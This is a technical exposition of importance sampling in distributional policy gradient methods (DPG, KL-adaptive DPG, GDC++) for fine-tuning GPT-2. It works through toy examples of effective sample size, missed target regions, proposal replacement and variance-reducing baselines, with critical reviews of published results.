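The two thresholds are now 140 times apart, and the number of samples needed is probably nearer the smaller one. Chatterjee and Diaconis use a similar coin-tossing example to argue that a threshold based on the variance can be far higher than accurate estimation requires. But the smaller threshold, 150, is only a rough figure, because the log-weight of a text from the target typically differs from its mean of 5 by about 3, which changes the weight by a factor of more than 20 in either direction.

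Length alone does not cause this growth. With a filter target and the base model as proposal, a passing text has weight 1/Z whatever its length. Agapiou and colleagues stress that importance sampling degrades when mismatches keep accumulating, and that adding dimensions does little harm if later ones matter less and less. For DPG, length becomes a problem when the proposal differs slightly from the target throughout the text, as a partly trained policy may. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) address this during generation by dropping unpromising partial texts and copying promising ones, using a learned estimate of how each will score once finished.

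### Bounded and unbounded weights

When the proposal q is fixed to the base model, the weight P/q for a filter target is at most 1. For the other common targets, P/q is exp(λ·φ(x)) or exp(r(x)/β), so it is also bounded above if the features φ or rewards r are bounded.

On-policy training has no such ceiling, because the weight P(x)/π_θ(x) grows without limit as the policy's probability for x falls. For example, the policy (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005) from the previous section has learned to produce C but neglects D. Each sequence adds p(x)²/π(x) to the second moment, so C adds 0.81/0.595 = 1.36 and D adds 0.01/0.005 = 2. D accounts for about 60 percent of the total of 3.36, though the policy produces it only once in 200 draws on average. The effective size of a batch of 100 is therefore 100/3.36, or about 30.

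Now let the probability of D fall to 0.00005 and give the difference to A.

| Proposal | Acceptance rate | 1 + χ² | exp(D_KL) | Effective size of a batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy with π(D) = 0.005 | 0.60 | 3.36 | 1.96 | 30 |
| Policy with π(D) = 0.00005 | 0.595 | 201 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The last policy has six times the base model's acceptance rate, but its 1 + χ² is twenty times larger, which makes it a much worse proposal by that measure. Beh and colleagues prove that a proposal's acceptance rate is at least exp(−D_KL(p, q)), so samples from a proposal close to the target in forward KL must pass the filter often. The table shows that the converse is false, because a policy's samples can pass the filter often even when the policy almost never produces outputs that make up a tenth of the target distribution.

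Using exp(D_KL) as the number of draws needed is misleading here, because it gives about three, while a D appears only once in 20,000 draws on average. Chatterjee and Diaconis's condition does not hold, because log w is 0.4 for C and 7.6 for D, with nothing near the average of 1.1. Beh and colleagues' exact criterion handles this case better. It requires the weight of a text drawn from the target to be small compared with the number of draws. One target text in ten is a D with weight 2,000, so the batch has to be much larger than 2,000.

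Because the variance of the importance weights limits learning, DPG implementations have to be careful about when they replace the proposal with the current policy, and some cap the weights.

### Batches that miss part of the target

In a real problem, p is unknown, so the effective sample size can only be estimated from the batch. This estimate can be too high, which makes the importance weights seem less variable than they are.

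Under the policy with π(D) = 0.005, about 61 percent of 100-text batches contain no D. Such a batch has about 60 C's with equal weights and 40 texts with weight zero. When k weights are equal and the rest are zero, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² equals k, so the measured effective sample size is about 60, twice the true value.

| D's in the batch | Chance | Measured effective sample size | Estimated share of D (true value 10%) |
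|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 60 | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 22 | 18% |
| 2 | 8% | 18 | 31% |

A batch with one D has a measured effective sample size of only 22, because that D carries 18 percent of the total weight. But it is more useful than a batch without D, since it contains the only evidence that the policy should produce D more often. Discarding batches with a low effective sample size would remove exactly those that contain D.

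With one adjustable logit per sequence, a batch without D lowers D's logit by about 0.0005 times the learning rate, and a batch with one D raises it by about 0.02 times the learning rate. The average update is positive, as it should be, but most updates lower the logit. If D's probability falls to 0.00005, 99.5 percent of batches miss it. The problem is then easy to miss, because the effective sample size measured in those batches is still about 60, while the true value is 0.5.

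The same thing happens with trained models. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes neural samplers trained with the reverse KL on a target made of eight separate clusters. Samplers that covered only two clusters missed 78 to 87 percent of the target, yet their measured effective sample sizes were between 90 and 97 percent of the batch. These samplers produced continuous data, but the weights are calculated the same way for text.

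A different formula does not help if the batch contains no samples from the missing part. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over many batches, and suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. This works when π(D) = 0.005, because the batches that contain a D raise the average to about 0.08. It fails if D never appears, and they give a counterexample of this kind, in which one point holds about half of the target's probability and the proposal almost never draws it. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) found that the measured effective sample size varied a lot between runs when the true one was low. This variation is another warning sign, but it also depends on sometimes sampling the neglected part.

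A more reliable check uses samples from the target. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) makes this distinction and notes that such samples may take a lot of computation to obtain. For a filter target, each one takes 1/Z base-model draws on average. In the toy case, 1,000 draws from the base model yield about 100 passing texts, of which about ten are D's with weight p/π = 20. The average weight of the passing texts directly estimates 1 + χ² and comes to about 3.36, the correct value.

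If Z is known, an average normalized weight below 1 in the policy's own samples also indicates that the policy has dropped part of the target. *Multilevel Generative Samplers for Investigating Critical Phenomena* (2025) reports this average alongside the effective sample size. In the toy case with π(D) = 0.00005, a thousand texts from the policy probably contain no D, and their average P/π is about 0.09, give or take 0.002. A separate estimate of Z from base-model samples gives 0.10. The gap of 0.01 is the missing tenth of the target, and it is detectable even with no D in the samples. A batch of 100 would be too small, because chance alone would move the average by about 0.007.

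### Unnormalized and self-normalized weights

The original algorithm uses the weights P/q without normalizing them, which leaves the unknown factor Z in the average update but adds no bias. Self-normalizing the weights in each batch removes Z but introduces a bias. Agapiou and colleagues show that this bias is at most 12(1 + χ²)/N for f between −1 and 1.

Self-normalization often reduces the variance, although Elvira and colleagues point out that neither estimate has the lower variance in every case. With a filter and the base model as proposal, the self-normalized estimate is a plain average over the passing texts, while the unnormalized estimate also varies with the number of texts that pass. Suppose we estimate the probability of C under p, which is 0.9, from a thousand base-model draws. The standard error is about 0.09 with the weights p/q and 0.03 with self-normalized weights. For D,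 whose probability is 0.1, the two standard errors are nearly the same, at 0.031 and 0.030. The self-normalized estimate is also unbiased in this special case, provided that at least one text passes.

When the policy is the proposal, the self-normalized estimate is biased. For π(D) = 0.005 and batches of 100, its estimate of D's share averages about 8.5 percent instead of the true 10 percent. Its typical total error is still smaller, about 11 percentage points compared with 14 for the estimate that uses p/q.

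With π(D) = 0.00005, both estimates of D's share are 0 in 99.5 percent of batches. When a D does appear, the estimate with p/q is 2,000 percent, which is far too high for a single batch but gives the right average over many. The self-normalized estimate is about 96 percent, so no single text can cause an enormous update, but the average over many batches is only about 0.5 percent. Averaging over more batches of the same size does not correct this bias, which depends on the size of each batch.

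## Replacing the proposal as the policy improves

The trained policy approximates the target, so it is a natural proposal for further training. Khalifa and colleagues sample from a frozen copy of the policy, and replace the copy when they estimate that the current policy is closer to the target. This algorithm, KL-adaptive DPG, is the training step of their framework, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), in which the user lists filters or desired frequencies and the program builds P from them.

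### The algorithm

Both the policy π_θ and the proposal q start as the base model. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw K texts from q, in batches, and after each batch change θ using the weights P(x)/q(x). Leave q alone.
2. Average the K weights. This gives Ẑ, the round's estimate of Z.
3. Update Z_MA, the mean of Ẑ over all rounds so far.
4. Estimate D_KL(p, π_θ) and D_KL(p, q) from the same K texts and Z_MA.
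5. If the estimate for the policy is lower, copy the policy into q.

Khalifa and colleagues set K to 20,480 and the batch size to 2,048, which makes ten updates per round.

The average weight estimates Z for any q that can generate every text p can, so the program can average over rounds even though q changes between them. Z_MA counts all rounds equally, although later rounds should be more accurate because q is closer to p by then. For a word that occurs in one text in 10,000, the first round contains about two passing texts, so that round's Ẑ can easily be off by 70 percent by chance.

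### The two distance estimates

To estimate the forward KL without samples from p, we write p(x) as P(x)/Z and apply importance sampling:

D_KL(p, π) = Σ p(x) log( P(x) / (Z π(x)) )

= −log Z + Σ p(x) log( P(x)/π(x) )

= −log Z + (1/Z) Σ q(x) · [ P(x)/q(x) ] · log( P(x)/π(x) )

The last sum is an average over draws from q. Replacing π with q inside the logarithm gives D_KL(p, q). Texts that fail the filter contribute nothing to either divergence.

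Khalifa and colleagues also tried the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 to 1, and they estimate it in a similar way:

TVD(p, π) = ½ Σ |p(x) − π(x)| = ½ Σ q(x) · | π(x)/q(x) − P(x)/(Z q(x)) |

If π is q, this is half the average distance of the normalized weights from 1. The chi-square divergence averages the square of that distance, so a few very large weights affect it much more.

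Take the toy case with the base model as q and the policy (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005). A thousand draws in the expected proportions give these estimates:

| | Forward KL from p | Total variation from p |
|---|---|---|
| Current proposal (the base model) | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Policy | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The policy is closer on both measures and becomes the new proposal.

Subtracting one KL estimate from the other shows that the test is simpler than it looks. The two −log Z_MA terms cancel, and the remaining 1/Z_MA is a positive factor that cannot change the sign. The policy therefore wins exactly when

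Σ [ P(x)/q(x) ] · log π_θ(x) > Σ [ P(x)/q(x) ] · log q(x)

with both sums over the K sampled texts. This is a comparison of weighted log-likelihoods, much like the 2019 perplexity test, with weighted samples in place of held-out texts. The estimate of Z has no influence on the decision. It matters for reporting how far the policy still is from p, and for the total variation test, where Z does not cancel.

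### What a frozen proposal gains and costs

Kruszewski and colleagues give stability as the reason for keeping q frozen. The toy case shows why this helps. If q is the base model, one draw in 100 is a D with weight P/q = 1, however the policy has changed. Even if the policy's probability of D falls to 0.00005, it still gets a steady supply of D's to learn from. With on-policy sampling, it would rarely draw a D, and the correction would come in one large jump when it did.

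If the proposal q stays fixed, its samples don't improve as the policy does. The average gradient shrinks as the policy approaches p, but the noise stays at a level set by the distance between q and p. If the policy has reached p while q is still the base model, the noise in each update is about √10 (roughly three) times what samples from p would give. When texts from q rarely meet the requirement, most of the computation also goes into texts that fail it.

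Standard reinforcement learning has a different problem with old samples. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it, so the weights become more uneven as training changes the policy. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that this ratio has severe variance over long sequences. The usual remedy is an approximation that corrects each token separately. DPG avoids the problem while q is frozen, because its weights are then fixed, but it cannot correct token by token and still follow the gradient of the forward KL, because P scores the whole text.

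Replacing q also has a drawback, because the weights for a filter target are then no longer capped at 1. The weight of a passing text becomes a(x)/q(x), which can be very large if the new q gives that text much less probability than a does.

The first proposal doesn't have to be the base model. Suppose someone has already trained a policy for one set of requirements, with target p, and now wants to add another, which gives a new target p′. Khalifa and colleagues show that

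D_KL(p′, a) = D_KL(p′, p) + D_KL(p, a)

so p is at least as close to p′ as the base model is. For example, if one base-model text in 20 is about sports and one sports text in 50 mentions Canada, a text that does both takes 1,000 draws from the base model on average but only 50 from p. The existing policy merely approximates p, so the formula doesn't guarantee that it is the better starting point. Khalifa and colleagues expect that it would be, but did not run the experiment.

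### What the replacement test can miss

The policy has an advantage in the test because it has just trained on the texts that the test uses. Just after a replacement, the policy and q are identical. Let S be the sum of [P(x)/q(x)] ∇log π_θ(x) over the next round's texts. With small, plain gradient steps, training moves θ in the direction of S, and the weighted log-likelihood of those texts rises in proportion to the squared length of S. This increase is positive for practically any sample, even an unrepresentative one. The test can therefore detect steps that were too large, but it is poor at detecting a policy that has overfitted to one round's texts. Running the test on the next K draws, before training on them, would remove the advantage without extra sampling.

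A more serious weakness is that both estimates use draws from q. If q never generates some part of the target, the policy can abandon that part without any effect on the test. Suppose q has already let D's probability fall to 0.00005, as in the earlier example of a missed region, and the policy has moved on to (0.20, 0.05, 0.75, 10⁻⁹). A round of 20,480 draws contains no D about 36 percent of the time. With Z at its correct value of 0.1, such a round gives these estimates:

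| | True forward KL | Estimate without any D |
|---|---|---|
| Current proposal, with q(D) = 0.00005 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Policy, with π(D) = 10⁻⁹ | 2.01 | 0.39 |

The policy is farther from the target than q, but the test selects it as the new proposal, and D is almost never sampled after that. A single sample of D in that round would have reversed the decision.

Comparing the average weight, Ẑ, with Z_MA, a separate estimate of Z, would give a warning here, and the algorithm already computes both. In this round Ẑ would be about 0.09, while Z_MA would still be near 0.10 if most earlier proposals had covered D.

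Exact distances would not always prevent a bad replacement either. The policy with π(D) = 0.00005 is closer to the target than the base model is in both forward KL and total variation (0.40 against 0.90), although its 1 + χ² is twenty times as large. Khalifa and colleagues say they know of no obviously best measure for judging a proposal, which is why they tried two. Another option is to estimate the policy's 1 + χ² from the same draws by averaging p(x)²/(q(x)π_θ(x)). A thousand base-model draws contain about ten D's, and with ten the average is about 201, which would have stopped the replacement. But the estimate is noisy, and it also fails if the draws contain no D's.

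### The ablation

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether adaptation helps by comparing three versions of the algorithm: one with the KL test, one with the total variation test, and one that kept the base model, GPT-2 small, as the proposal throughout. They used each version to train a model to include a given word in every text, for three words of different rarity, with three random seeds and 10,000 updates per run.

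The adaptive versions converged faster, and their lead grew with the rarity of the word. Khalifa and colleagues present this as training curves and give no figure for the speed-up. A count of passing texts makes the result easy to understand. If the ablation used batches of 2,048, like the main experiments, the fixed proposal supplied roughly this many:

| Word | Frequency in base-model texts | Passing texts per batch | Passing texts in 10,000 updates |
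|---|---|---|---|
| "US" | 0.007 | 14 | 143,000 |
| "Paris" | 0.0005 | 1 | 10,000 |
| "Vampire" | 0.00009 | 0.2 | 1,800 |

For "Vampire", more than 80% of batches contained no useful texts. An adaptive proposal overcomes this because each small gain in the policy's pass rate increases the number of useful texts in later rounds.

With a fixed proposal, the algorithm amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh samples. On that reading, sampling from an improved policy matters a great deal when samples rarely meet the requirement, and much less when they often do.

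The KL and total variation tests led to similar convergence rates. This could mean that both tests are good, or that the policy passed nearly every time. The ablation can't show which, because it has no version that copies the policy into q every ten updates without testing, and no on-policy version. It is good evidence for updating the proposal, but little evidence about whether the test helps.

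### Results with GPT-2

The main experiments covered 17 filters on GPT-2 small: nine single words, four word lists on topics such as kitchens and politics, and four classifiers for sentiment or clickbait. Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with REINFORCE with either the filter or P(x) as its reward, and with a method by Ziegler and colleagues that maximizes the filter reward minus a KL penalty.

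GDC came closest to the target in forward KL and had the best diversity overall. REINFORCE with the filter reward soon satisfied the filters, but its texts degenerated into repetition such as "high quality performance high quality performance". With P(x) as the reward and a filter for very positive text, all 10,000 sampled texts were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. The KL-penalized method satisfied the filters slightly more often than GDC, but in the same task two sentences made up about 80 percent of its output. It lost diversity in five of the 17 tasks.

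These comparisons somewhat favor GDC. It used 2,048 texts per update and the KL-penalized method used 256, so after the same number of updates GDC had seen eight times as many texts. More samples would probably not fix REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward, since its optimal policy generates only a single sentence. GDC's average pass rate was still rising, and short of 100 percent, when training stopped. That was after 30,000 updates according to the main text, but 3,000 according to the appendix.

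GDC can also target how often a feature appears in a model's output. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4 percent of the biographies it then generated were about women, judging by their pronouns. They used GDC to train the model toward a goal of 50 percent. The share rose to 35.6 percent according to the paper's main text, or 36.7 percent according to its table and figure.

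Rarity does not explain the shortfall. With the starting model as proposal, 1 + χ² for a 50 percent target is only about 3.6, so a batch of 2,048 is equivalent to about 560 exact samples. The target itself may explain part of the shortfall. Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting the weight λ once the squared error in the frequencies fell below 0.01, which allows a single frequency to be off by up to ten percentage points. If the fit started near λ = 0 and approached 50 percent from below, it would have stopped at about 40 percent, and the policy would have come fairly close to that target.

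This cannot fully explain the results of the other experiments. When the goals were 40 percent each for science and art and 10 percent each for business and sports, science rose from 1.5 percent to only about 20 percent. Art rose from about 10 to 31.6 percent, sports fell from 19.5 to 11.9 percent, and business stayed close to its goal, at 10.2 percent. In four further runs, the goals were for all biographies to be about a single profession and half to be about women. The share about the chosen profession ranged from 74.7 percent (science) to 92.9 percent (sports), and the share about women ranged from 28.8 to 37.7 percent.

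### Compilable code and the disco toolkit

*Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) applied KL-adaptive DPG to Python functions. The base model used the GPT-2 small architecture and was trained on 713,000 functions, and 56 percent of its output compiled. In 250 updates, KL-adaptive DPG raised this rate and brought the policy closer to the target, while the functions stayed diverse and became only slightly shorter. REINFORCE produced mostly one-line functions when its reward was the compilability filter, and the same function every time when its reward was P(x). These results are evidence that the method works outside natural language, but they are not a demanding test of adaptation, because more than 1,100 of the 2,048 texts in each batch compiled, and were therefore useful, from the start.

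The *disco* library lets users run these methods in a few lines of Python. The user loads a model, specifies the features and their desired frequencies, and starts a "tuner" that runs DPG and logs the estimated forward KL to the target. Kruszewski and colleagues used the library to show why users should monitor that estimate. They trained GPT-2 small to use the word "amazing", with batches of 128 to 4,096 texts and about four million texts per run. With small batches, a respectable share of the texts contained the word, but the KL divergence was very high. With batches of 4,096, 57 percent of the texts contained the word and the forward KL was 1.47.

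For a filter target, the forward KL is the sum of log(1/pass rate) and the KL divergence from p to the policy's distribution conditioned on passing the filter. In the run with the largest batches, the first term is 0.56 and the second is 0.91. The second term is above zero because the policy generates passing texts in the wrong proportions, which the pass rate does not measure.

### Adaptive proposals in later work

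Zhao and colleagues used DPG in 2024 to train proposals for sequential Monte Carlo, the method that drops and copies partial texts during generation.

The proposal can also be adapted without training the model. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) adds random Gaussian shifts to the vectors from which a model computes its logits. It weights the results by importance sampling, moves the center of the Gaussian to the weighted average, and repeats this several times. As in DPG, the proposal is adapted because one far from the target needs many samples.

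*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* describes a case in which the policy is the wrong proposal. Its method, RePULSe, looks for texts that the current policy could produce but a reward model scores badly, then makes them less likely. The target is the policy's distribution multiplied by exp(−β r(x)), so it changes whenever the policy does. As the policy improves, it produces fewer bad texts, so RePULSe trains a separate language model as the proposal. It trains this model continually, using a forward KL objective to cover as many kinds of bad text as possible.

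Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues tested RePULSe on the small model DistilGPT2 with one prompt and two-token outputs, which let them calculate the total probability of a list of bad words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, at nearly the same average reward. Each RePULSe step needs samples from both the policy and the proposal and takes about twice as long as a standard step, so they gave RePULSe half as many policy updates to keep the comparison fair.

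## Subtracting a baseline to reduce gradient variance

Updates are noisy even with a perfect proposal. If the policy already equals the target and supplies its own samples, each update still makes the sampled text more likely, and the updates are zero only on average. Korbak and colleagues reduce this noise with a baseline, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. They subtract a number B from each reward to get the advantage, then multiply the advantage by ∇log π_θ(x). Texts with above-average rewards then become more likely and texts with below-average rewards less likely.

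### Why subtracting Z leaves the average update unchanged

The usual baseline is the policy's mean reward. DPG has a pseudo-reward P(x)/π_θ(x) instead of a reward, and its mean under the policy is Z, as shown earlier. The update becomes

θ ← θ + α · [ P(x)/π_θ(x) − Z ] · ∇log π_θ(x)

The average of the subtracted part is

Σ π_θ(x) · Z · ∇log π_θ(x) = Z Σ ∇π_θ(x) = Z ∇ Σ π_θ(x) = Z ∇1 = 0

The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting any constant baseline B therefore doesn't bias the gradient estimate, though a badly chosen B can make it noisier.

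Go and colleagues give a second derivation that changes the loss instead of the gradient. For the forward KL, this amounts to adding the sum of π_θ(x) − p(x) over all texts to the loss. The sum is zero for every policy, so the value of the loss doesn't change. But when we estimate the gradient from samples, each sampled text contributes an extra −∇log π_θ(x) to the descent step. This is the same as subtracting a baseline of 1 from the normalized weights p/π_θ, or Z from the unnormalized ones.

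### What the baseline changes

Take the partly trained policy from the toy case again:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.005 |
| Pseudo-reward P/π | 0 | 0 | 0.151 | 2 |
| Advantage P/π − Z | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.051 | 1.9 |

Without the baseline, a sampled A or B has no effect, so these sequences lose probability only when the policy samples a C or a D. Subtracting the baseline makes each sampled A or B lower its own probability directly. The average update to each logit stays the same, but the 40 percent of samples that fail the filter now contribute to it.

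Subtracting the baseline reduces the second moment of the pseudo-reward (the average of its square) from 0.0336 to 0.0236. In general, the second moment falls from Z²(1 + χ²) to Z²χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence χ²(p, π_θ). The baseline therefore removes a fraction 1/(1 + χ²) of the second moment, which is 30 percent here. The effective sample size is the same fraction of the batch.

When the policy equals p, the pseudo-reward is 0.1 for both C and D. Subtracting the baseline makes the advantage zero for every sample, which reduces the second moment from 0.01 to 0. A policy that reaches the target therefore stays there. Without the baseline, it keeps moving randomly around the target unless the learning rate shrinks.

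When the target is rare under the base model, subtracting a baseline barely reduces gradient variance at first. Suppose one base-model text in 10,000 passes the filter and the policy is still the base model, as it is at the start of training. With the baseline, a passing text has an advantage of 0.9999 instead of 1, and a failing text has −0.0001 instead of 0, so the second moment falls by only 0.01%. The problem at this stage is that batches contain few or no passing texts, which subtracting a baseline doesn't change.

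### The variance of the gradient and the best constant

Subtracting a constant from a random quantity does not change its variance. In the toy case, the on-policy variance of the pseudo-reward is 0.0236 with or without the baseline. The baseline can change the variance of the gradient, because the gradient contains the pseudo-reward multiplied by ∇log π_θ(x), which varies from text to text.

For one sampled text, the variance of the gradient with baseline B is

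Σ π_θ(x) (R(x) − B)² ‖∇log π_θ(x)‖² − ‖average gradient‖²

where R is the pseudo-reward and the double bars denote length. The second term does not depend on B. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives the best constant:

B* = Σ π_θ(x) R(x) ‖∇log π_θ(x)‖² / Σ π_θ(x) ‖∇log π_θ(x)‖²

This is the mean of the pseudo-reward weighted by each text's squared gradient length, so it equals Z if the pseudo-reward and the squared gradient length are uncorrelated. Korbak and colleagues derive the formula for ordinary rewards in an appendix, and it carries over to DPG at any fixed θ. They credit the original proof to Weaver and Tao in 2001 and note that practitioners rarely use the optimal baseline. Computing it requires each text's gradient length, but training programs normally compute only the summed gradient of a batch.

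The variance is a quadratic function of B with its minimum at B*, so using Z as the baseline reduces the variance as long as Z is less than 2B*. If the texts with high pseudo-rewards have much smaller gradients than the others, Z can exceed 2B* and increase the variance.

The next table gives the gradient variance in the toy case for a single on-policy sample, added up over the four logits.

| Policy | No baseline | Baseline Z | Best constant |
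|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1255 | 0.1026 | 0.0846 |
| (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005) | 0.0305 | 0.0283 | 0.0278 |
| (0.03, 0.01, 0.87, 0.09) | 0.0020 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| p | 0.0018 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, subtracting Z reduces the gradient variance by only 7 percent, although the second moment of the pseudo-reward falls by 30 percent. Most of the noise comes from the rare D's, and subtracting Z only lowers their pseudo-reward of 2 to an advantage of 1.9. The best constant baseline does little better. In the third row, 96 percent of samples pass, in nearly the right proportions, and the baseline removes about two thirds of the variance. So the baseline helps most late in training, and it cannot fix a policy that rarely samples part of the target.

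### The off-policy form and GDC++

KL-adaptive DPG samples from a frozen proposal q, so subtracting a plain Z would bias the gradient, because the average of ∇log π_θ(x) is zero under the policy but generally not under q. With one logit per sequence, the average gradient for each logit would be Z(p(x) − q(x)), which does not depend on the policy. Training would therefore keep moving the logits in the same direction even after the policy had reached the target.

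An importance weight corrects this. Multiplying the baseline by π_θ(x)/q(x) turns the average under q back into an average under the policy:

Σ q(x) · Z · [ π_θ(x)/q(x) ] · ∇log π_θ(x) = Z Σ ∇π_θ(x) = 0

Korbak and colleagues add this baseline to KL-adaptive DPG and call the result GDC++. Its update is

θ ← θ + α · [ P(x)/q(x) − Z · π_θ(x)/q(x) ] · ∇log π_θ(x)

The bracket is the off-policy advantage, and its mean under q is Z − Z = 0. The rest of the algorithm, including the rule for replacing q, stays the same. The baseline adds negligible computation because the program already evaluates log π_θ(x) to find its gradient. As with the original weight, automatic differentiation has to treat the whole bracket as a constant.

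Since P(x) = Z · p(x), the bracket equals Z · (p(x) − π_θ(x))/q(x), which is zero for every text when the policy equals p, whatever q is. Without the baseline, a frozen proposal would keep adding noise to the gradient after the policy had reached p.

The baseline can also help more off-policy than on-policy. If q is the base model and the policy is (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005), the baseline reduces the gradient variance from 0.0362 to 0.0155. The policy has already learned to produce C, so the baseline subtracts most of the weight of each sampled C. Unlike a constant, it also reduces the variance of the pseudo-reward, from 0.09 to 0.021.

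But the ratio π_θ(x)/q(x) is also random, and it adds noise if the policy has raised a text's probability far above both p and q. Suppose q is frozen at (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005). A batch of 100 with two D's gives an estimate that D should make up about 31 percent of the output, so suppose the policy has overshot to (0.10, 0.05, 0.55, 0.30). Each sampled D now has a weight P/q of 2 and a baseline of 6, which gives an advantage of −4. The average update is still correct, since D is now too common, but it depends on a sequence that q produces once in 200 draws, and the gradient variance rises from 0.0185 to 0.064. In long texts, small differences between the policy and q at each token can make π_θ(x)/q(x) vary just as widely. These differences add less noise when p differs from q in the same way, because the two terms of the advantage then largely cancel.

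### Estimating Z over the whole of training

The formulas use the exact value of Z, but a program has to estimate it. This is easier than estimating an ordinary mean reward, which changes with the policy. If the reward is 1 for passing the filter, its mean might start at 0.001 and end at 0.7. An average over all of training would then be far too low at the end, so the program has to rely on recent samples. Z depends only on P, so GDC++ can use Z_MA, an average over all rounds, which KL-adaptive DPG already keeps for its distance estimates.

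An error in the estimated baseline has little effect. If the policy equals p and the estimate is 10 percent too high, each advantage is −0.1 times the pseudo-reward, and the variance is 1 percent of what it would be without a baseline. The estimate also introduces no bias if it comes from earlier samples. If it includes the text being weighted, it depends on that text, and the proof that the subtracted term averages to zero no longer applies.

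Go and colleagues used a baseline of 1 for the forward KL with normalized weights, because the mean pseudo-reward is exactly 1 in that case. The mean is not known for the other divergences they tried, so they used a moving average that favors recent samples.

### The leave-one-out baseline

For a leave-one-out baseline, the program samples several texts for the same prompt, and each text's baseline is the mean pseudo-reward of the others. This needs no separate estimate of the mean. The texts are sampled independently, so the gradient stays unbiased for a given pseudo-reward. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues used this baseline in 2025 for their theorem prover, with four attempted proofs per problem. They capped the pseudo-reward and varied the divergence, so the mean pseudo-reward was generally not a known constant.

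They point out that including a text in its own baseline, as the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO does, introduces a bias. With N texts, subtracting the mean of all N gives (N − 1)/N times the leave-one-out advantage. For four texts, every advantage is therefore a quarter too small. If every prompt has the same number of texts, this has the same effect as a smaller learning rate.

The leave-one-out baseline is noisy because it is a mean over only three texts. With the plain pseudo-reward P/π, it makes the second moment of the advantage 4/3 as large as the exact Z would. For the policy (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005), the second moment is 0.0315, compared with 0.0236 for the exact Z and 0.0336 for no baseline, so most of the reduction from using Z is lost. The leave-one-out baseline still has Z's most useful property, which is that every advantage is zero when the policy equals the target,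 because all four pseudo-rewards are then equal.

### Results on ten tasks

Korbak and colleagues compared GDC and GDC++ on ten tasks, using GPT-2 small and texts of 40 tokens. Six tasks were filters, of which two used a single word, two a word list and two a sentiment classifier. The other four used a version of the model fine-tuned on biographies and set desired frequencies, such as women in half the texts or each of four topics in a quarter of them. In the table, the first two columns of figures show how fully the policy met the requirements, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a filter, this is the acceptance rate.

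| Task | Met, GDC | Met, GDC++ | Forward KL, GDC | Forward KL, GDC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.65 | 0.69 | 2.57 | 2.10 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 0.75 | 0.77 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Science words | 0.52 | 0.54 | 2.27 | 1.78 |
| Politics words | 0.58 | 0.49 | 2.70 | 2.01 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.72 | 1.66 |
| Half women | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
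| Four topics | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Half women, all sports | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Half women, all science | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.52 | 1.41 |

GDC++ met the requirements better in seven of the ten tasks, but mostly by one to four percentage points. Its policies also stayed closer to the base model in all ten. The forward KL fell in nine tasks. Korbak and colleagues claim it fell in all ten, but in their figures for the sports task it rose from 0.24 to 0.87.

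Some of the KL estimates are doubtful. For a filter, the forward KL from the target to the base model should equal log(1/Z). The reported value for the science words, 2.79, fits this, since 6 percent of base-model texts contain one. For "WikiLeaks" the reported value of 8.54 implies that about one text in 5,000 contains the word, but the stated frequency is one in 100,000. In the task about women and science, the reported value for the base model is zero, although the base model is far from meeting the requirements. The comparisons between GDC and GDC++ are probably more reliable than the absolute values, at least for the common filters. The main results also have no error bars. Korbak and colleagues say that the variation between random seeds was negligible, but differences as small as 1.68 against 1.67 are too small to be meaningful.

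Even with the baseline, GDC++ had a lower acceptance rate than KL-penalized reinforcement learning. On the word lists and sentiment filters, 49 to 60 percent of GDC++ samples passed, compared with 95 to 100 percent for KL-penalized reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning samples were less diverse, and their forward KL was between 5.7 and 8.5, compared with about 1.7 to 2.0 for GDC++.

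### Batch sizes and measured variance

Korbak and colleagues found that the baseline helped most with small batches. They repeated the "amazing" task and the four-topic task with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 texts, and GDC++ did better than GDC at every size. On the "amazing" task with batches of 256, GDC++ reached an acceptance rate of 50 percent after one million samples, while GDC never reached it. With batches of 2,048, GDC++ needed four million samples to reach 50 percent.

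By this count, training took about 3,900 updates with the small batches and about 1,950 with the large ones. Each large batch held eight times as many texts, so the small batches used a quarter of the samples overall. This saving comes from the smaller batch size, which the baseline made workable. Korbak and colleagues do not report how many samples GDC needed with batches of 2,048, so we cannot tell from this result how much the baseline saves with large batches.

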